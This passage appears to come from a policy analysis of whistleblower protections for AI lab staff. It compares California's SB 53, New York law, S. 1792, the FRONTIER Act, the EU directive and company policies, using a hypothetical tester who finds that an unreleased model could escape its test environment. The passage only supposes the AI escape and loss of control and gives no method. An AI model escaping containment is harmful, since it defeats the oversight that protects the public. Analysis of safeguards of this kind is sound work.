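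Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the bill, defended it as the first he knew of to protect warnings about practices that break no law. The Public Press found that federal laws on aviation, cars and railways already protected such warnings, and covered contractors too.

The Public Press overstates its case when it says that SB 53 doesn't protect employees who speak up before harm occurs. The requirement that someone has already been hurt appears in the definition of a critical safety incident, which helps decide which employees the Act covers. The definition of catastrophic risk, which concerns future harm, determines what those employees may report. Rosenberg's crystal ball is also an exaggeration, since the tester needs reasonable cause for her belief but doesn't have to prove it. She does have to estimate the size of a disaster nobody has seen, though, and a cautious lawyer might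 tell her that the estimate is shaky.

### General whistleblower laws in California and New York

California's general whistleblower statute, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, protects employees in every industry who report a suspected breach of the law to a government agency, a manager, a colleague with power to investigate, or a public body holding an inquiry. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's summary, it also forbids employers to adopt rules that prevent such reports. SB 53 also bars frontier developers from signing contracts that prevent them. These protections do not cover a tester who reports a danger that breaks no law.

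SB 53 has still made the older statute more useful by turning some of a lab's safety promises into legal duties. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it, and they may not make materially false or misleading statements about such risks. Frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Any employee, including the colleague on the product team, may report a breach of these duties.

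So the tester should read her lab's framework before she calls anyone. If it promises to test models of this kind only on machines with no internet access, and hers had access, the lab has probably broken the law. She would then not need to argue about whether the danger could cause 50 deaths. Labs therefore have a reason to keep their frameworks vague, even though staff have a reason to want detailed ones.

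New York's general whistleblower statute would protect some AI researchers better than California's. It covers employees who report what they reasonably believe is a "substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". According to the Institute for Law & AI, a danger to a single person can be enough, and the statute, unlike California's, also covers contractors. The state's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, sets rules for frontier developers but leaves the protection of their staff to this statute.

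Before going to a public body, a worker in New York must normally try in good faith to alert her employer and give it a reasonable chance to fix the problem. There are exceptions, including for an imminent and serious danger. The tester has already told her managers, so she could go to officials with some confidence. New York's statute doesn't appear to ban contract terms that conflict with it the way SB 53 does, although a lab that used such a term to punish a protected report would be retaliating. The main difficulty is that the statute protects people who work in New York, and most of the leading American labs do much of their research in California.

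### The bills in Congress

The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), known as S. 1792, would give people across the United States something close to New York's standard. Senator Charles Grassley, a Republican, introduced it in May 2025 with five colleagues from both parties. It covers current and former employees and independent contractors, whatever their jobs. They could report:

- a violation of federal law connected with AI
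- a security lapse that might let someone steal advanced AI technology
- a "failure to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security

They could report to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, any member of Congress, or people inside the company with authority to act. Congress may matter most to the tester because a senator can question a lab's chief executive at a public hearing about a danger that breaks no law, which a state official is unlikely to do. SB 53 protects reports to a "federal authority", a term that may not include members of Congress.

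An employee who won a retaliation case would get her job back with her old seniority, twice her lost pay with interest, and her legal costs. She would first complain to the Department of Labor. If the department had not decided within 180 days, she could go to federal court and ask for a jury. The bill would also forbid discrimination in the terms of "post-employment", which might cover shutting a former employee out of a tender offer because she had spoken to the government.

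The most detailed criticism of the bill comes from Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act Suggestions & Policy Analysis*, published by AIWI and the Center for AI Risk Management and Alignment. They want the bill to pass, but object to the phrase "failure to appropriately respond". No other federal whistleblower law uses the phrase, and a lab could cite even a cosmetic response as proof that it had responded. They say a whistleblower would have to show both that there was a danger and that the response to it was inadequate.

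The tester probably shouldn't have to prove either point, because the bill protects reports of conduct that the employee "reasonably believes" fits the definition. The phrase does make the timing of her report matter. If she had gone to the regulator before telling her managers, the lab could argue that it had not yet had a chance to fail. Because her managers have heard her and done nothing, she could argue that it has had that chance.

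The bill has no specific provision for unvested stock, and Gitau and colleagues describe the case law as unsettled. If the tester earned $500,000 a year (an invented figure) and won her case a year after her dismissal, double back pay would come to $1 million plus interest. Before interest, that is half of the $2 million in unvested stock in the earlier example. Reinstatement might restart her vesting, but she might not want to return to a lab that had fired her.

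On contracts, the bill is weaker than SB 53. Nobody could sign away the rights it grants, even by agreeing to settle disputes in private arbitration. But it doesn't stop a lab from asking staff to sign a clause that appears to forbid the reports the bill protects, and a researcher who believed the clause was enforceable would stay quiet. Gitau and colleagues want a ban on impeding reports, modelled on SEC Rule 21F-17.

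They also suggest presuming that any punishment within 90 days of a report is retaliation, fining companies up to 1 per cent of worldwide revenue, and protecting visa status. A researcher on a work visa who loses her job may have to leave the country, and that could frighten her more than losing her stock. The presumption would help someone dismissed soon after speaking up, but an employer could avoid it by waiting until day 91.

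Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections in June 2026 as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Sayidali and colleagues, three of the four people who wrote the AIWI paper, called the defence bill the proposal's best chance of a vote. In early December it was unclear whether the amendment would pass, and The Washington Sun reported that lawmakers were still weighing what the bill should say about chip exports.

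A second proposal is narrower. Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* describes a ban on retaliation against employees and contractors for lawfully reporting "a violation of federal AI law", with remedies that match those in S. 1792. The summary does not mention dangers that break no law, so the proposal would not help the tester.

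For three years, the draft would override state laws that specifically target the development of AI models. If a court decided that SB 53's whistleblower section was such a law, California's safety staff would lose their protection for reporting catastrophic risks and receive one that covered only reports of lawbreaking. General whistleblower statutes such as New York's would remain in force.

The draft has one useful provision for staff who want to talk to experts. The text that Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) published would require large developers to give licensed outside auditors access to "personnel" as well as records. An auditor could then ask to interview the tester. Answering a question that the law entitled the auditor to ask is safer for her than sending a message on Signal.

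In July 2026 part of this draft became the FRONTIER Act. Its sponsors introduced it as part of the same framework, according to Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). But Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists no whistleblower section. The bill would stop states from imposing their own duties on transparency, auditing and incident reporting, and the summary names SB 53 as a target. California's ban on retaliation might survive, since it isn't one of those duties. The bill might still remove state duties whose breach staff can now report, although staff could report breaches of the federal duties that replaced them.

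After the Hugging Face intrusion, Representative Suhas Subramanyam sought to add language on containing AI systems to the FRONTIER Act (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). If federal law required labs to contain their models, a badly built test environment could be a violation, and California's general whistleblower statute would protect any employee who reported it, including a tester.

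LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) showed the bill pending in a House committee in September, and none of these proposals appears to have become law by December 2026. Bills that don't pass before the new Congress meets in January must be reintroduced. Industry is also asking for federal rules. *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards* (Dille, 2026) reported that the Chamber of Progress hoped the incoming Democratic majority would pay more attention to consumer protection. S. 1792 has sponsors from both parties, so the change of majority shouldn't hurt it much.

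### The European directive and the AI Act

The European Union's whistleblower directive of 2019 protects employees, contractors, job applicants, shareholders and people who help a whistleblower. Since August 2026 it has covered breaches of the EU's AI Act. EU countries apply it through their own laws, so details vary.

Suppose the tester works in a lab's Dublin office. She could report inside the company or go straight to an authority, such as the European Commission's AI Office, which runs an anonymous reporting tool. The directive sets deadlines of seven days to acknowledge a report and three months to give feedback. If the lab punished her, it would have to prove that it had another reason. She could not sign away these rights in a contract, and her confidentiality agreement would not bind her if she reasonably believed the disclosure was necessary to reveal a breach.

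However, the directive covers breaches of EU law, and her lab has committed none. She could still argue that it applies, because it also covers conduct that defeats the purpose of a law and breaches that are very likely to occur. The AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce systemic risks, which include losing control of a model. A lab that ignored an obvious escape route might be failing in that duty.

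The argument is harder to make because the model is unreleased. The AI Act generally exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, although the Commission also expects developers of the most powerful models to manage their risks during development. The researcher might have a case if the lab planned to release the model in Europe, but probably not if it planned to use the model only internally, even though the model's escape could be just as dangerous.

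### Telling the newspaper

Of these instruments, only the directive expressly protects some disclosures to the press. It protects them under conditions that OpenAI lists in the European appendix to its policy, such as when an earlier report led to no timely action.

These conditions fit the tester's plan well, since she wants to try the regulator first. But they apply only if there is a breach to report.

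| | Status in December 2026 | Regulator | Newspaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force | Protected, if she is safety staff and an escape could cause harm above the threshold | Not protected |
| California's general statute | In force | Not protected, as no law is broken | Not protected |
| New York's general statute | In force | Protected, normally after she has told her employer | Not protected |
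| S. 1792 and the defence-bill amendment | Not law | Protected, if the lab has failed to respond properly | Not protected |
| Great American AI Act | Draft | Not protected, as no law is broken | Not protected |
| EU directive | In force | Protected only if she can point to a likely breach of the AI Act | The same, and only if regulators fail to act or another exception applies |

The American rules that protect warnings about legal but dangerous activity don't cover warnings made to the press. The European rule that covers disclosures to the press applies only to breaches of law. British law can protect someone who warns journalists about a danger even if no law has been broken, but only under strict conditions.

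Gitau and colleagues propose adding a version of the European conditions to S. 1792, so that an employee could go public if reporting had failed or would be futile, or if the danger was imminent and serious. Because the bill also covers dangers that break no law, this change would protect the tester's whole plan. Lawmakers may well resist it, because a newspaper's readers would include people who wanted to exploit the escape route. Congress could address this by protecting the warning but not the technical details.

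A tester who had reported to the regulator without result could go to a newspaper with public facts and her own opinion. If she included what she had seen in the tests, she would probably have no legal protection in California.

### What the companies promise

California's SB 53 now sets minimum standards for company whistleblower policies. A large developer must let covered employees report a catastrophic risk anonymously inside the company, and must update them every month on its investigation. It must also share the reports with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, leaving out anyone accused in them, so that concerns reach people above the employee's managers.

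An employee may use the channel if she believes in good faith that there is a danger, but the ban on retaliation protects her only if she also has reasonable cause for that belief. A sincere employee with weak evidence could therefore use the channel properly and still have no retaliation claim under that section if the company identified her. The Institute for Law & AI warns that identifying her might not be difficult, since few people may have access to the channel and nothing explicitly forbids the company from trying.

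Companies can offer more than this, but few have told the public what they offer. OpenAI published its full policy in October 2024 and expanded it in January 2026. At that point, according to AIWI, it was the only major AI company to have published its full policy, while Anthropic had shared details of its policy and promised to publish it. The Information described OpenAI's update as following similar steps by Anthropic. When AIWI campaigned for companies to publish their policies, one company, which The Information did not name, sent it a cease-and-desist letter.

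The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index scores companies on whether they say publicly that their secrecy agreements can't prevent whistleblowing about safety. AIWI gives the scores, out of 10, from the edition it describes as the latest in January 2026:

| Company | Score |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | 10 |
| OpenAI | 7 |
| Google | 7 |
| Meta | 0 |
| xAI | 0 |

A zero here means that the company has disclosed no such protection, though it may have one privately. But Meta's record gives some reason for concern. It obtained an order against Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director who had signed a non-disparagement agreement. The Future of Life Institute notes that a British MP said Wynn-Williams faced a $50,000 fine for each breach. Meta says she signed voluntarily and must honor the agreement. At xAI, the reviewers found a leak about a project that asked more than 200 staff to record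 their faces to train Grok, but they found no public response from the company.

The scores measure companies' stated policies, which can differ from their behaviour. OpenAI had its policy 7 months before it dismissed the three safety researchers. In late 2025, the institute's reviewers recorded no known whistleblower or retaliation incidents at OpenAI or Anthropic since that summer. This is weak evidence that there were none, because the record would not include an employee whom a company had successfully silenced.

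AIWI found three main weaknesses in OpenAI's policy. The promise not to retaliate may be voluntary, which would make it hard to enforce in court. The policy doesn't assure staff that, if they sue, the company won't use lawyer-client privilege to withhold the records of an investigation. It is also unclear how independent the people who handle concerns are from the legal department, human resources and executives.

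The second weakness could hurt the tester most, because if her lab investigated her warning through its lawyers, concluded that she was right and then dismissed her, she might never be able to show a court the findings. The company could fix this by promising to hand them over in any retaliation case, with the trade secrets under seal.

A product-team employee at OpenAI has no statutory protection for reporting a danger that breaks no law. Their only assurance may be OpenAI's promise that staff can always go to an outside authority. That promise doesn't cover talking to the press, and its value depends on whether OpenAI keeps it.

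Anthropic's commitment on non-disparagement clauses helps a little more at this last stage. If the tester worked there, a non-disparagement clause should not stop her from telling a reporter that she thought the company's containment was inadequate. She still could not share the test logs that had convinced her.
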